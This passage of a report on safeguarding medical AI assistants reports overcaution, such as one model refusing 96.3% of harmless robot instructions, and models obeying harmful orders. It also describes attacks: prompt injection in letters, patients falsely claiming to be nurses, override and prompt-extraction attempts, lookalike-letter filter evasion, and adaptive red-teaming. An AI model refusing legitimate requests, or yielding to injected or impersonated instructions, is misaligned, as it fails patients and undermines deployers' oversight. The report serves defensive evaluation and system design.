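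Accountability is another reason for a model to defer to its deployer. A regulator can inspect a hospital and a court can hold it liable, but a model bears no responsibility for its judgement. This argument is strong for a licensed hospital but weak for an anonymous account, and a hierarchy that ranks instructions only by position gives both the same authority.

One reason to limit the system prompt's authority is that patients did not choose the prompt and usually cannot read it. Yang and colleagues recommend making all prompts visible to users. That would help a careful reader spot a blatantly harmful instruction, but few patients would recognise a dangerous drug combination.

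A deployer's interests can also differ from the patient's. Harvard Medical School points out that a medical model may amplify the values of physicians, administrators or insurers. An insurer could configure an assistant to favour cheaper treatments, and each answer might still look reasonable on its own. Medicine already limits employers' authority over professionals. For example, a pharmacist who receives a dangerous order should question it even if the hospital's most senior doctor signed it.

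Most of the arguments for broad authority concern rules that restrict or specialise the assistant, while those for narrow authority concern rules that make it act against the patient's interests, so the two sets conflict less than they seem to. A developer could therefore let deployers restrict what a model discusses but never let them make it deceive patients about their health or hide that they need help. The medication assistant would still refuse to discuss ibuprofen, but it would tell the patient to ask a pharmacist before taking any. A patient who faked an emergency would gain little from an exception that only let the model refer her to urgent care.

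The palliative team would still need a way to show that its doses are legitimate, perhaps by having the developer verify the hospital. Commercial influence is harder to limit. A hospital may legitimately tell its assistant to prefer one of two equivalent drugs because it costs less, and a dishonest deployer may give the same instruction because the manufacturer pays the deployer to do so. The model can't distinguish the two cases from the text alone, so a regulator or auditor would have to look at the contracts.

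## Warnings and training that strengthen the hierarchy

A hospital with a sound system prompt still needs a model that follows it. The simplest defence is a one-sentence warning in the prompt, which any deployer can add. Other defences change the model itself and mostly depend on its developer.

### A one-line caution

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *Communications Medicine*, August 2025) tested whether a warning makes models less likely to elaborate on invented medical details. The study was led from Mount Sinai. Physicians designed 300 cases, according to Medical Economics (2025), and each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail. They then repeated the test with a one-line caution that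 the information might be inaccurate.

| | Without caution | With caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best performer | 53% | 23% |

The caution removed a third of the errors on average and more than half of GPT-4o's. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that it cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the average reduction. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, made no significant difference.

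Even with the caution, models elaborated on the invented detail in more than 40% of cases. The study tested how models handle false facts, not whether they rank a deployer's instructions above a user's. A similar caution might help the medication assistant with a poisoned leaflet, but it could also make the model question a real disease that rarely appears in its training data. A hospital should test the caution on real rare diseases before relying on it.

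Warnings about instructions have had mixed results. The reminder in the study of unsafe orders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models on the conflicts in IHEval with and without a prompt explaining the hierarchy. The explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 11.4% to 14.4% but lowered the scores of three Qwen 2.5 models by 2.1 to 5.0 percentage points. The newer models in IH-Benchmark responded much better to added warnings, perhaps because their developers had already trained them to give system prompts more weight.

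### Training on conflicting instructions

Wallace and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request with several parts, put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction, or to refuse if ignoring that instruction left nothing to answer.

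A developer could apply this to the medication assistant's rule against changing doses by varying only the patient's message and keeping the system prompt the same in every example.

| What the patient asks | Reply the model learns to give | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What to do about last night's missed warfarin tablet, with the answer in Spanish | The leaflet's advice, in Spanish | Follow a compatible request |
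| The same question, plus a claim that the assistant may now set doses | The leaflet's advice, with no new dose | Ignore the conflicting part |
| Only for a higher dose | A refusal and the pharmacist's number | Refuse when nothing else remains |
| What dose her list of medicines shows | The dose on the list | Answer a legitimate request that looks forbidden |

The developer can produce the second reply by deleting the false claim and letting the model answer the rest. Training then makes this reply more likely even when the claim is present. The last row is the legitimate request that the model must still answer. Without examples like it, the model might learn to refuse whenever a patient mentions a dose. The developer would also need examples with many other rules, or the model might learn only this one.

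Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version trained similarly but without hierarchy examples. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by up to 63%. The researchers deliberately excluded jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web browsing from the training data, and the model became more resistant to those too. Training also worked much better than a system prompt that explained the hierarchy, although combining the two sometimes gave the best result.

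The authors expected powerful attacks to keep working, and early outside testing supported this. In July 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined the hierarchy protection in GPT-4o mini. Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that Rehberger found it had little effect on common injection methods and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

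### IH-Challenge

In March 2026, OpenAI released a training set for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several replies to each prompt, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this can go wrong. The model may fail because the task is too hard, which teaches it nothing about which instructions take priority. If the scorer is a language model, it may misjudge a subtle conflict between instructions. The model may also find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

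Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, therefore used simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying only in a set format. They define the correct behaviour by narrowing the set of acceptable replies one role at a time. Let *B*₀ be all possible replies, and *Cᵢ* the replies that satisfy the role at level *i*, starting from the top:

**Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁**

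If the warfarin patient asks for Spanish, the set narrows to replies that satisfy both her and the hospital. If she asks for a new dose, no reply satisfies both, so the set doesn't change. If she asked for both at once, the formula, taken literally, would also discard her request for Spanish, because it accepts or rejects each role's instructions as a whole. The 2024 examples handle this better because they remove only the conflicting part.

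A second model, with its safety training removed, writes the conflicting messages. It tries a message on the model in training, checks whether the program passed the reply, and revises the message within a limited number of attempts. The attacks have to improve as the model in training improves.

The assistant's dose rule would have to change for this method, because a short program can't reliably recognise advice to change a dose. A trainer could use a narrower rule, that replies must never contain a figure in milligrams, and have the attacking model write messages that try to extract one. In the matching legitimate example, the system prompt would permit disclosure of the 3 mg on the patient's list. Her message would look just as suspicious, but the reply would pass only if it contained the figure. Guo and colleagues built such examples with passwords that the system prompt marks as not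 confidential.

GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after training on the full set. The table shows some of the individual results, including two measures of general quality.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instruction over user's | 83% | 95% |
| System instruction over user's | 84% | 95% |
| System instruction over developer's | 86% | 86% |
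| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Chat replies that beat those of OpenAI's older o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first row matters most to a hospital, because its rules have developer authority in OpenAI's ranking. The result in the third row did not change, though that is the level at which OpenAI's limits have to outrank a malicious deployer's instructions. The training seems to have made the model more likely to follow deployers over users, but no better at resisting deployers.

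The scores in the last two rows fell after training. OpenAI's announcement lists them under the heading "No capability regressions", while the paper more accurately calls them slight regressions. The 19 task types involve passwords, banned words, personal data and output formats, so the gain on a clinical rule is unknown.

### Instructions inside documents

A tool that summarises letters should not follow any instructions in them. To train for this, Wallace and colleagues gave the model a temporary system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as part of the text. They discarded the examples where the model followed an injected instruction anyway, then removed the temporary message and trained the model on the remaining replies, so that it learned to behave as though the message were still there.

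According to Wallace and colleagues, *StruQ* (2024), by Chen, Piet and colleagues, applies this principle to everything in the user's input. That suits a letter summariser, where the hospital writes the task and the letter is the only input. It would work poorly for the medication assistant, because the model would also ignore a patient's request for Spanish or shorter sentences.

Neither method covers a letter that contains a false claim and no instruction, like the persuasive notes in Sakib and colleagues' experiment.

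### Marking the source of every token

In a normal prompt, only the role markers at the start and end of a message show who wrote it. A different approach puts the label on every token. A model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents it in later calculations. Instructional Segment Embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a second list of numbers for the token's source:

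**input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its source**

The model learns separate source embeddings for system text, user text and data. The word "stop" would then have a different input representation in the hospital's rules than in an imported letter. An attacker who copied the role markers into a letter would gain less, because the hospital's software assigns the source label and the letter's wording can't change it. This protection could be useful because control tokens were the more effective way to insert a drug recommendation in Hauke and colleagues' discharge letters.

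The label marks where text came from, but the model must still be trained to follow the right source when sources conflict. Hospitals that rent a closed model can't add the embeddings, because that requires retraining the model. Zeng and colleagues describe the method but did not test it, so their results don't show how it compares with other defences.

According to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), research on source embeddings and conflict training has addressed only instructions in text, not those in images. A hospital that accepts scanned letters can't assume that either defence will work on instructions in them.

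### Steering the model as it replies

Zeng and colleagues developed V-Steer, which needs no training and changes the model's calculations after it has read the prompt. A model combines information from different tokens in many small units called *attention heads*. Each head computes a weighted sum:

**output = Σ αₜvₜ**

Here *vₜ* is a list of numbers representing what token *t* contributes, and *αₜ* is the weight the head gives that token. V-Steer multiplies *vₜ* by 3.5 for tokens in the system's instruction and by 0.25 for tokens in the conflicting request. If a head gave the instruction a weight of 0.2 and the request a weight of 0.8, their effective weights would become 0.7 and 0.2. V-Steer makes this change only in heads where the request influenced the first word of the reply more than the instruction did.

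The table shows how often models followed the system prompt in the formatting conflicts from *Control Illusion*. The middle column shows the results with an added sentence telling the model that it must always follow the constraint.

| Model | No defence | Added sentence | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 83.2% |

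With the added sentence, almost the same heads still favoured the user, which may explain why it helped so little. Steering was much less effective on IHEval's safety conflicts. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 15.2% to 39.1%, while the best trained version of the same model reached 85.5%. A cruder form of steering, combined with a prompt explaining the hierarchy, reached 75.4%.

That cruder form turns down the user's entire message, so it doesn't need to locate the conflicting sentence, but it usually turns down the question too. It lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting lowered the MMLU score by only 1.9 points and still raised compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 60.6%. The precise version also lowered scores in two safety categories, by 8.6 and 7.5 points, when instructions agreed.

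A hospital could use V-Steer only with a model whose internal calculations it can edit, which in practice means an open-weight model. The tested models are also old, and the method doesn't determine which text should have priority. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues successfully used it to strengthen the less authoritative of two sources, such as an intern against a chief executive. If an attacker had rewritten the system prompt, V-Steer would strengthen the attacker's version.

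### Harmful orders to a hospital robot

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested a warning and medical training in the same setting. They asked 72 models to plan the actions of a robot in a simulated patient room. The system prompt described the robot's role, its 11 skills and the room, which held three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, one at a time, in nine categories such as delaying emergency care, stealing supplies and violating privacy. A GPT-5.4 judge counted a response as a violation if it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

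| Group | Models | Median violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 26 | 23.7% |
| Open-weight | 46 | 72.8% |

The mean across all models was 54.4%, with a range of 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models generally did better, as did larger ones among the open-weight models. Nakao and Takemoto point out that privacy rules push many hospitals towards models they can run themselves, which were the less safe group.

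Models refused instructions to steal or destroy things more readily than instructions to delay emergency care or make changes to medical devices. One instruction, for the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, could pass for a legitimate order.

The researchers also compared 14 medically tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts. Medical tuning reduced violations in seven pairs. The average fall of 3.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Training a model to answer medical questions doesn't necessarily teach it when to refuse. When Chen and colleagues trained models specifically to refuse illogical drug requests, the refusal rate rose sharply.

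For the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly, both in the system prompt and after the harmful instruction. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. Fifteen models improved, but the best of the 17 still complied with 71.9% of the harmful instructions.

These rates measure unsafe output. Most violations don't show that a model ranked a user above a deployer, because the basic system prompt gave the robot a job without forbidding the harmful acts. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could. Reasoning improved compliance considerably in IH-Benchmark, so some of the models might do better in the configuration a hospital would choose.

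### What over-refusal costs

Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and wording to check whether the safer models were refusing everything. Most were not. The 72 models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, with no clear link between violations and over-refusal. Within the Claude family, though, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them.

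With the reminder, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Refusing that many would make the robot useless, but a hospital that measured only violations might have counted the reminder as a success.

Training can produce the same result, though it is harder to notice. If every training example contains a prohibition, a model can earn a perfect score by refusing every time. Guo and colleagues measured this effect by leaving out the training examples in which refusal counts as failure.

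| Measure | All examples | Without the legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to conflicting instructions | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Score on over-refusal tests | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Higher scores are better in every row. The second model looks better on robustness and safety, but it refuses to answer far more people with legitimate questions.

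Small increases in over-refusal matter because most patients aren't trying to break the assistant's rules. Suppose the medication assistant receives 10,000 messages a month and 100 of them try to break a rule (the numbers are invented). Raising its success rate on those 100 from 84% to 94% would prevent ten failures. If the same change made it refuse an extra 1% of the other messages, it would turn away 99 legitimate requests. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the harm in each case. Preventing one overdose could outweigh making many patients ask again, but a patient who can't find out what to do about a missed tablet may guess.

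### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a saved collection of attacks. These tests are easy to repeat, but the attacks stay the same while the defence changes. A real attacker can read each refusal and try something else. The trained GPT-5-Mini's perfect score on OpenAI's internal injection test therefore shows only that it resisted every attack in that test.

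Guo and colleagues also tested it against adaptive attackers. In one experiment, they froze the model and trained a second model to attack it, rewarding each successful attack. Attacks rarely worked at first but succeeded steadily more often as training continued.

In the other, 127 paid workers tried to break the models' rules, revising their attacks as they went. Most combinations of model and task had a $510 bounty, to be shared among the workers who succeeded.

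| | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per task | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| Tasks in which the worker succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The training clearly helped, since workers tried harder against the trained model but succeeded about a third as often. They still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, even though the model almost never failed on a single attempt. Having a second model check the replies reduced this to 7.1%, although the same check had added little on fixed attacks. Fixed tests can therefore underestimate some defences as well as overestimate others.

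The 11.7% figure may be optimistic for a hospital, because the workers attacked the kinds of task the model had trained on and were ordinary remote workers rather than security specialists. To test its dose rule, a hospital would need people to attack that rule on the model and settings it plans to use, with enough time to learn from the refusals.

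## Controls outside the model

Training makes a model less likely to break its deployer's rules, but a patient's message or the text of a letter can still lead it to do so. Hospitals therefore need controls that work even when this happens. Many of these controls are ordinary software that checks who has signed in and limits which records the model can read and which actions it can start, regardless of what is typed in the chat.

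Goh and colleagues propose a workflow that arranges such controls in four stages. Software first authenticates users and limits how many requests they can send, then screens their input for known attacks. If the model generates a tool call, another check compares it with a list of permitted actions. A clinician then approves or rejects any action with serious consequences, such as a change to a record, and a final filter scans the text before delivery. Developers build the filters, the hospital's IT staff run the logins and logs, and a clinical governance committee decides which functions to permit. Goh and colleagues say the workflow still needs validation in real hospitals.

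### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the hospital also lets its medication assistant draft refill requests. The warfarin patient takes 3 mg a day. She writes that she is a nurse, that her clinic doubled her dose to 6 mg after yesterday's blood test, and that she needs a refill at the new dose. None of this is true, but the model treats her claims as true, drafts the refill, and tells her to start the higher dose tonight.

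#### Identity and access to records

When a patient signs in, the portal records that role and passes it directly to the other software. If she claims to be a nurse, the claim can influence the model, but it doesn't give her access to staff functions. This control can't detect someone else using her phone, and it doesn't affect requests she makes as herself.

A role written only into the prompt offers less protection. *Permit* (2026) tested such access limits on Llama 3.1 8B with users who told the model to ignore its rules or posed as someone with more privileges, and found a leakage rate of 14.0%. Passwords don't belong in the prompt either, because attackers may be able to extract it. Goh and colleagues cite a study in which a multi-turn attack raised the average success rate of prompt extraction from 17.7% to 86.2% across ten models.

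The record tool should take the patient's identifier from the login, so that the model can't choose whose chart to open. A benchmark from Scale AI works roughly this way. Its database covers 364,627 patients, but agents read one patient's chart at a time through tools with fixed limits. A hospital could restrict its assistant further, to the patient's list of medicines. That would reduce what can leak, but the assistant couldn't check the user's account against blood results or clinic notes.

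#### Permitted actions and doses

The refill tool accepts only listed drugs at the listed dose, a restriction similar to the limits in Utah's pilot. It rejects the 6 mg draft regardless of the model's confidence.

A simpler dose check, which rejects only doses outside the usual range, would have let this one through, because many people take 6 mg of warfarin a day. The software has to compare the request with her own prescription, and that works only if the prescription on record is correct. If a clerk's error or an intruder had changed the record to 6 mg, the refill would have passed.

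A language model would be a poor choice for comparing 6 with 3, because its accuracy can fall as its workload grows. A few lines of code can make the same comparison without this problem. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave models batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five tasks to 16.6% with 80. Splitting the work among several agents helped, but accuracy still fell from 90.6% to 65.3%.

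#### Screening the text

The input filter does not flag her message because the message contains no attempt to cancel the assistant's rules. Filters are better at detecting known attacks, but they can miss even those if the attacker replaces some letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

Filters can also rewrite text. Lee and colleagues' MPIB benchmark includes one small model that removes hostile commands from the user's message while keeping the clinical question, and another that neutralises instructions in retrieved documents. Either might delete a sentence telling the assistant to ignore the hospital, but a statement about an invented blood test contains no command for them to remove.

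An output filter could withhold any reply to a patient that contains a dose. It would stop "take 6 mg tonight" but could miss "take two instead of one". It would also stop the assistant from reading out the 3 mg dose on her medication list, which she is entitled to know.

#### Approval and logs

If the refill tool had let the draft through, a clinician would have had to approve it. She would probably notice the problem if her screen showed the 3 mg prescription beside the 6 mg request. The model's neat summary of the patient's story would give her much less reason to look.

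*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* gives some idea of how often clinicians catch bad suggestions in practice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a model within their record system in 2024. The model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final documentation. If each encounter had one, clinicians let 58% through. The tool also fully resolved risks in the clinicians' own first notes in 118 encounters. These clinicians were using an adviser rather than checking a queue of drafts, so a formal approval step might catch more harmful recommendations. It might also catch fewer if staff tire of checking, or if they work through the case with a model that has been steering them towards harm.

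Logs are the last control, and the patient may already have taken the tablets by the time anyone reads them. They let the hospital find the conversation, connect it with other attempts under the same login and phone the patient. Goh and colleagues recommend recording blocked requests too, since these show what people are trying to do.

### Records that belong to someone else

Software also needs to check the patient's identity when a model writes to a record. In an October 2025 preprint, *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, Klang and colleagues tested whether models notice when a visit's identifying details don't match the patient's. Agents copied diagnosis codes from the headers of real emergency-department visits into a patient's record. Each batch had ten visits by the same patient, and the researchers altered one by swapping in another patient's whole header, changing one digit of the record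 number, or shifting the age. The agents could record "unknown" if uncertain.

Six models made 1.2 million tool calls and frequently copied codes into the wrong chart. GPT-4.1 flagged a swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never caught the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of swapped headers and under 1% of the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, but it left out a response in 12.6% of cases, which may have accidentally kept some codes out of the wrong chart.

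This was poor judgement rather than a hierarchy failure, and ordinary code can easily prevent it. A program that compares the record number on the visit with the number on the open chart will catch every one-digit change. The review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* calls for fixed checks of this kind before an agent acts, and warns that a mix-up could put the wrong person on a stroke protocol. The program would also have to compare ages or dates of birth to catch the shifted age. It would still miss a note filed under another patient's number.

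### Fifteen fixed rules

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, at Duke University, made the identity comparison one of 15 rules in a larger system, which they tested in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*. Each model had to attach a *safety card* to its reply, a structured form stating what kind of reply it was, how confident the model was, what information was missing and which patient any tool call concerned. Software then applied the rules in five groups, called gates:

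- **Format:** the card is complete and readable.
- **Authority:** the reply stays within its declared type, and replies to patients contain no diagnoses or treatment recommendations.
- **Completeness:** the model doesn't recommend treatment when it has marked information as missing.
- **Tools:** patient identifiers match, and tool results support any recommendation.
- **Consistency:** removing facts from a case doesn't make the reply more specific.

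If a model labelled its reply as general education but included a specific dose, the authority gate would flag it. The software usually asked the model to repair a faulty reply, at most twice, before escalating it, but it immediately blocked any reply with a wrong patient identifier.

The researchers tested five models on 200 invented scenarios, covering eight kinds of harm, and 200 scenarios derived from hospital records. They ran each under two protocols. With *handoff*, a fixed message telling the user to consult a clinician replaced every blocked or escalated reply. Without handoff, they scored the original reply as though the user had received it. The table shows results for the invented scenarios under the study's recommended configuration. The first three columns of figures give the share of replies that broke a rule.

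| Model | No supervision | Rules with handoff | Rules without handoff | Replies delivered with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

With handoff, all five models look safe, but for Qwen this required withholding almost half of its replies. If a hospital's 10,000 monthly messages resembled these scenarios, staff would have to handle about 4,850 of them with Qwen and 150 with Sonnet. Ordinary messages should trigger fewer interventions, because the researchers designed these scenarios to expose harm.

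The rules were fairly robust to pressure and to changes in the model. In a larger test of Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios from three hospital sites, the violation rate was 24.9% without supervision, 2.4% with repair alone, and 0.0% with repair and handoff. The rate with handoff stayed at 0.0% when language was added in which a clinician tried to override the system. Extra training damaged Llama 3.1 8B's ability to fill in its card, and its unsupervised violation rate on one benchmark rose from 12.7% to 51.0%, compared with 0.3% when the rules were active.

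These percentages don't measure how often the advice was dangerous, though. More than half of the rule breaches that the researchers counted for unsupervised Qwen on the invented scenarios were badly formed cards, which could accompany good advice. The researchers also scored withheld replies as safe, but no clinician took over those cases.

#### False alarms and missed errors

The study gives no false-alarm rate. An emergency physician reviewed 50 of the 70B model's cases, but the software had withheld 20 of those replies. For these, the physician saw only the replacement message and couldn't judge whether the original reply was sound. On the invented scenarios, the software withheld 1.5% of Sonnet's replies and 48.5% of Qwen's, so at most those shares could have been withheld wrongly.

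The physician rated none of the 20 replacement messages as harmful but found critical information missing from all of them, as expected from messages that only say to consult someone else. Of the 30 replies that had passed every rule, five were potentially harmful, including two that were potentially catastrophic. All five contained clinical reasoning errors, such as a misread laboratory result, which the rules were not designed to catch.

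Five out of 30 is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.3% to 33.6%. If that rate applied to all the replies the software delivered in the larger test, about 480 would be potentially harmful, with the interval giving a range of about 210 to 970. One physician's reading of 30 replies is weak evidence, but a hospital that saw only the 0.0% figure would not know these errors existed.

### The arithmetic of layers

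Goh and colleagues want independent layers, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system. Suppose the model gives in to 5% of attempts to get a dangerous dose, the filter misses 10% and the clinician misses 20%. If these failures are independent, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is:

**0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%**

That is 10 successes in 10,000 attempts. With a clinician who missed 58%, the rate suggested by the Kenyan records, it would be 29.

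The multiplication is valid only if getting past one layer makes an attempt no more likely to get past the next. In general, the chance is:

**P(model yields) × P(filter misses, given that the model yielded) × P(clinician misses, given that both failed)**

If the clinician believes everything that gets past the filter, the last term becomes 1 and the total rises to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, five times the first estimate. The clinician still catches 80% of all attempts, but the filter would have stopped all of those anyway.

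The increase is larger when the same text also gets the model to comply. In a hypothetical case, 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts are crude and 1,000 are plausible clinical prose. The invented rates below give each layer the same overall failure rate as before.

| | 9,000 crude attempts | 1,000 plausible attempts | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model yields | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Filter misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
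| Clinician misses | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Attempts that pass all three | 1.4 | 114.4 | 115.8 |

About 116 attempts now succeed, or 1.2%, almost 12 times the estimate for independent layers. Nearly all of them are plausible. A hospital that tested each layer separately would measure failure rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, but couldn't tell whether the combined failure rate was 0.1% or 1.2%. The combined rate could be as high as that of the most reliable layer, 5%, but no higher.

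A second language model used as a filter can repeat the first model's error if it reads the same altered note, and so can a clinician. An attacker needs little access to cause this shared failure. In the experiments by Sakib and colleagues, the attacker controlled only the text inserted into the record and couldn't see the messages the models exchanged.

Layers add more protection when they fail for different reasons. The refill tool's comparison of 6 mg with 3 mg could fail because someone configured it badly or changed the prescription, but not because the patient's story was convincing. A hospital can measure the combined risk by sending the same attacks through all of its layers and counting how many get through.

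### Advice in free text

In the warfarin example, the refill tool stopped the prescription, but the assistant had also told the patient, who already had the tablets at home, to start the higher dose that night. Fixed drug lists, dose checks on orders and clinician approval protect her only from things she must get through the hospital's systems. They don't block advice the assistant gives her in chat.

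In the example, only the output filter checks that sentence before she sees it. Advice can change a dose without naming a drug or giving a number, for instance by telling her to take the missed tablet with tonight's. A stricter filter would catch more of these replies but also block more legitimate answers about missed doses.

Missing advice is harder still to filter, because a reply that leaves out the danger of ibuprofen may contain nothing objectionable.

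A hospital could have a clinician read every reply, which would be slow and turn the chatbot into a messaging service. It could instead limit the model to choosing among passages that pharmacists have approved. That would rule out invented advice, but the model could still choose the wrong passage, and patients would lose the tailored answers that made the assistant useful.

Ordinary code can make up for some of the model's predictable omissions. If a patient's medication list includes warfarin, the portal could display a standard warning about ibuprofen beside the chat, whatever the model writes and even if the system prompt tells it to avoid the subject. This works only for dangers the hospital has anticipated, and patients may stop reading a warning they see every day.

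### What regulators ask for

The closest document to an international standard is a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). Its cybersecurity section covers poisoned data and three kinds of attack on the model: inversion, which recovers training data; extraction, which copies the model; and evasion, which uses crafted input to cause errors. The section doesn't mention prompt injection. A manufacturer could reasonably treat prompt injection as a form of evasion, but the draft doesn't call for this.

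The draft recommends several of the controls described above, including access control, logging, auditing and data validation. It also lists over-reliance on AI and verification fatigue among the risks manufacturers should consider. However, it states that it is neither regulation nor guidance and isn't comprehensive for generative AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, published in final form in February 2026, recommends how manufacturers should design and label devices and which documents they should submit before sale. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that these recommendations are non-binding. In practice, companies still have to answer the agency's questions. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase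 in questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning and access to personal data. The FDA has even asked about products whose only connection is a USB port.

It is less clear which chatbots these expectations cover. In a discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges open questions about how to regulate generative AI products that may fall within its jurisdiction. Son, who compared Korean, US and European requirements, points out that risk management for devices centres on harm to patients and may not fully capture threats to data integrity. An altered guideline in a document store is one such threat, and it may remain there for months before it harms anyone.

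Privacy law applies more directly to some of these controls. Goh and colleagues say hospitals must follow rules such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the European Union's GDPR where they apply, and they list limits on access to patient data among the safeguards a hospital needs. Those limits would help keep the assistant from showing one patient another's record, but they wouldn't stop it from telling a patient to take the wrong dose.

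## How far the evaluations can be trusted

If a vendor tells a hospital that the model behind its medication assistant failed 10% of a medical safety test, the hospital can't work out from that how often the assistant will change a patient's dose. It also needs to know what the testers counted as failure, whether the system prompt contained a rule, who judged the replies, how often they repeated each scenario, and which version of the model they tested.

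A model's failure rate can change severalfold depending on how failure is defined. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* ranks 20 models on how well they escalate serious medical cases. When the company revised its scoring, about two-thirds of the answers it had previously penalised were judged safe in a literature review. If the old scoring gave a model a hypothetical failure rate of 30%, the corrected rate for the same answers would be about 10%.

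If the vendor's test had no rule about doses, its 10% measures how often the model's output was unsafe, and the hospital still doesn't know whether the model would obey such a rule. The model's name also doesn't identify the version the vendor tested, because companies update models without renaming them. A hospital should ask for the dated version and the reasoning setting, since changing that setting changed GPT-5.4's score on IH-Benchmark by ten percentage points.

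### Errors without an attack

A model that gives bad advice under attack might have given the same advice without the attack. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how often models make severe errors when nobody is attacking them. The study used 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 altered versions. For these cases, 29 physicians rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The researchers then checked which of these actions each model recommended.

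The worst of 28 recent models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.6% of cases, and the best made roughly a third as many such errors. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a critical test. A plan that offered only reassurance was more harmful than any model's advice, so declining to help would not have been a safe default. Doctors had found these cases puzzling enough to ask a specialist, so the error rate for an ordinary question about a missed tablet may well be lower.

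An attack study needs a baseline from its own cases. If *b* is the rate of harmful answers without the attack and *a* is the rate with it, the share of safe answers that the attack made harmful is:

**(a − b) ÷ (1 − b)**

This assumes that the attack never corrects a bad answer. With 20% harmful answers before the attack and 30% during it, the attack made 12.5% of the safe answers harmful. Reporting only "30% harmful under attack" would greatly exaggerate its effect. The 94.4% in Lee and colleagues' study of tampered messages is convincing largely because the control rate was only 3.7%.

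Many attack studies look for one harmful recommendation, so they would miss an attack that makes the model leave out a warning. A model that says less can also look safer than it is. In an earlier version of NOHARM, prompting for less restraint improved GPT-5's safety score but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

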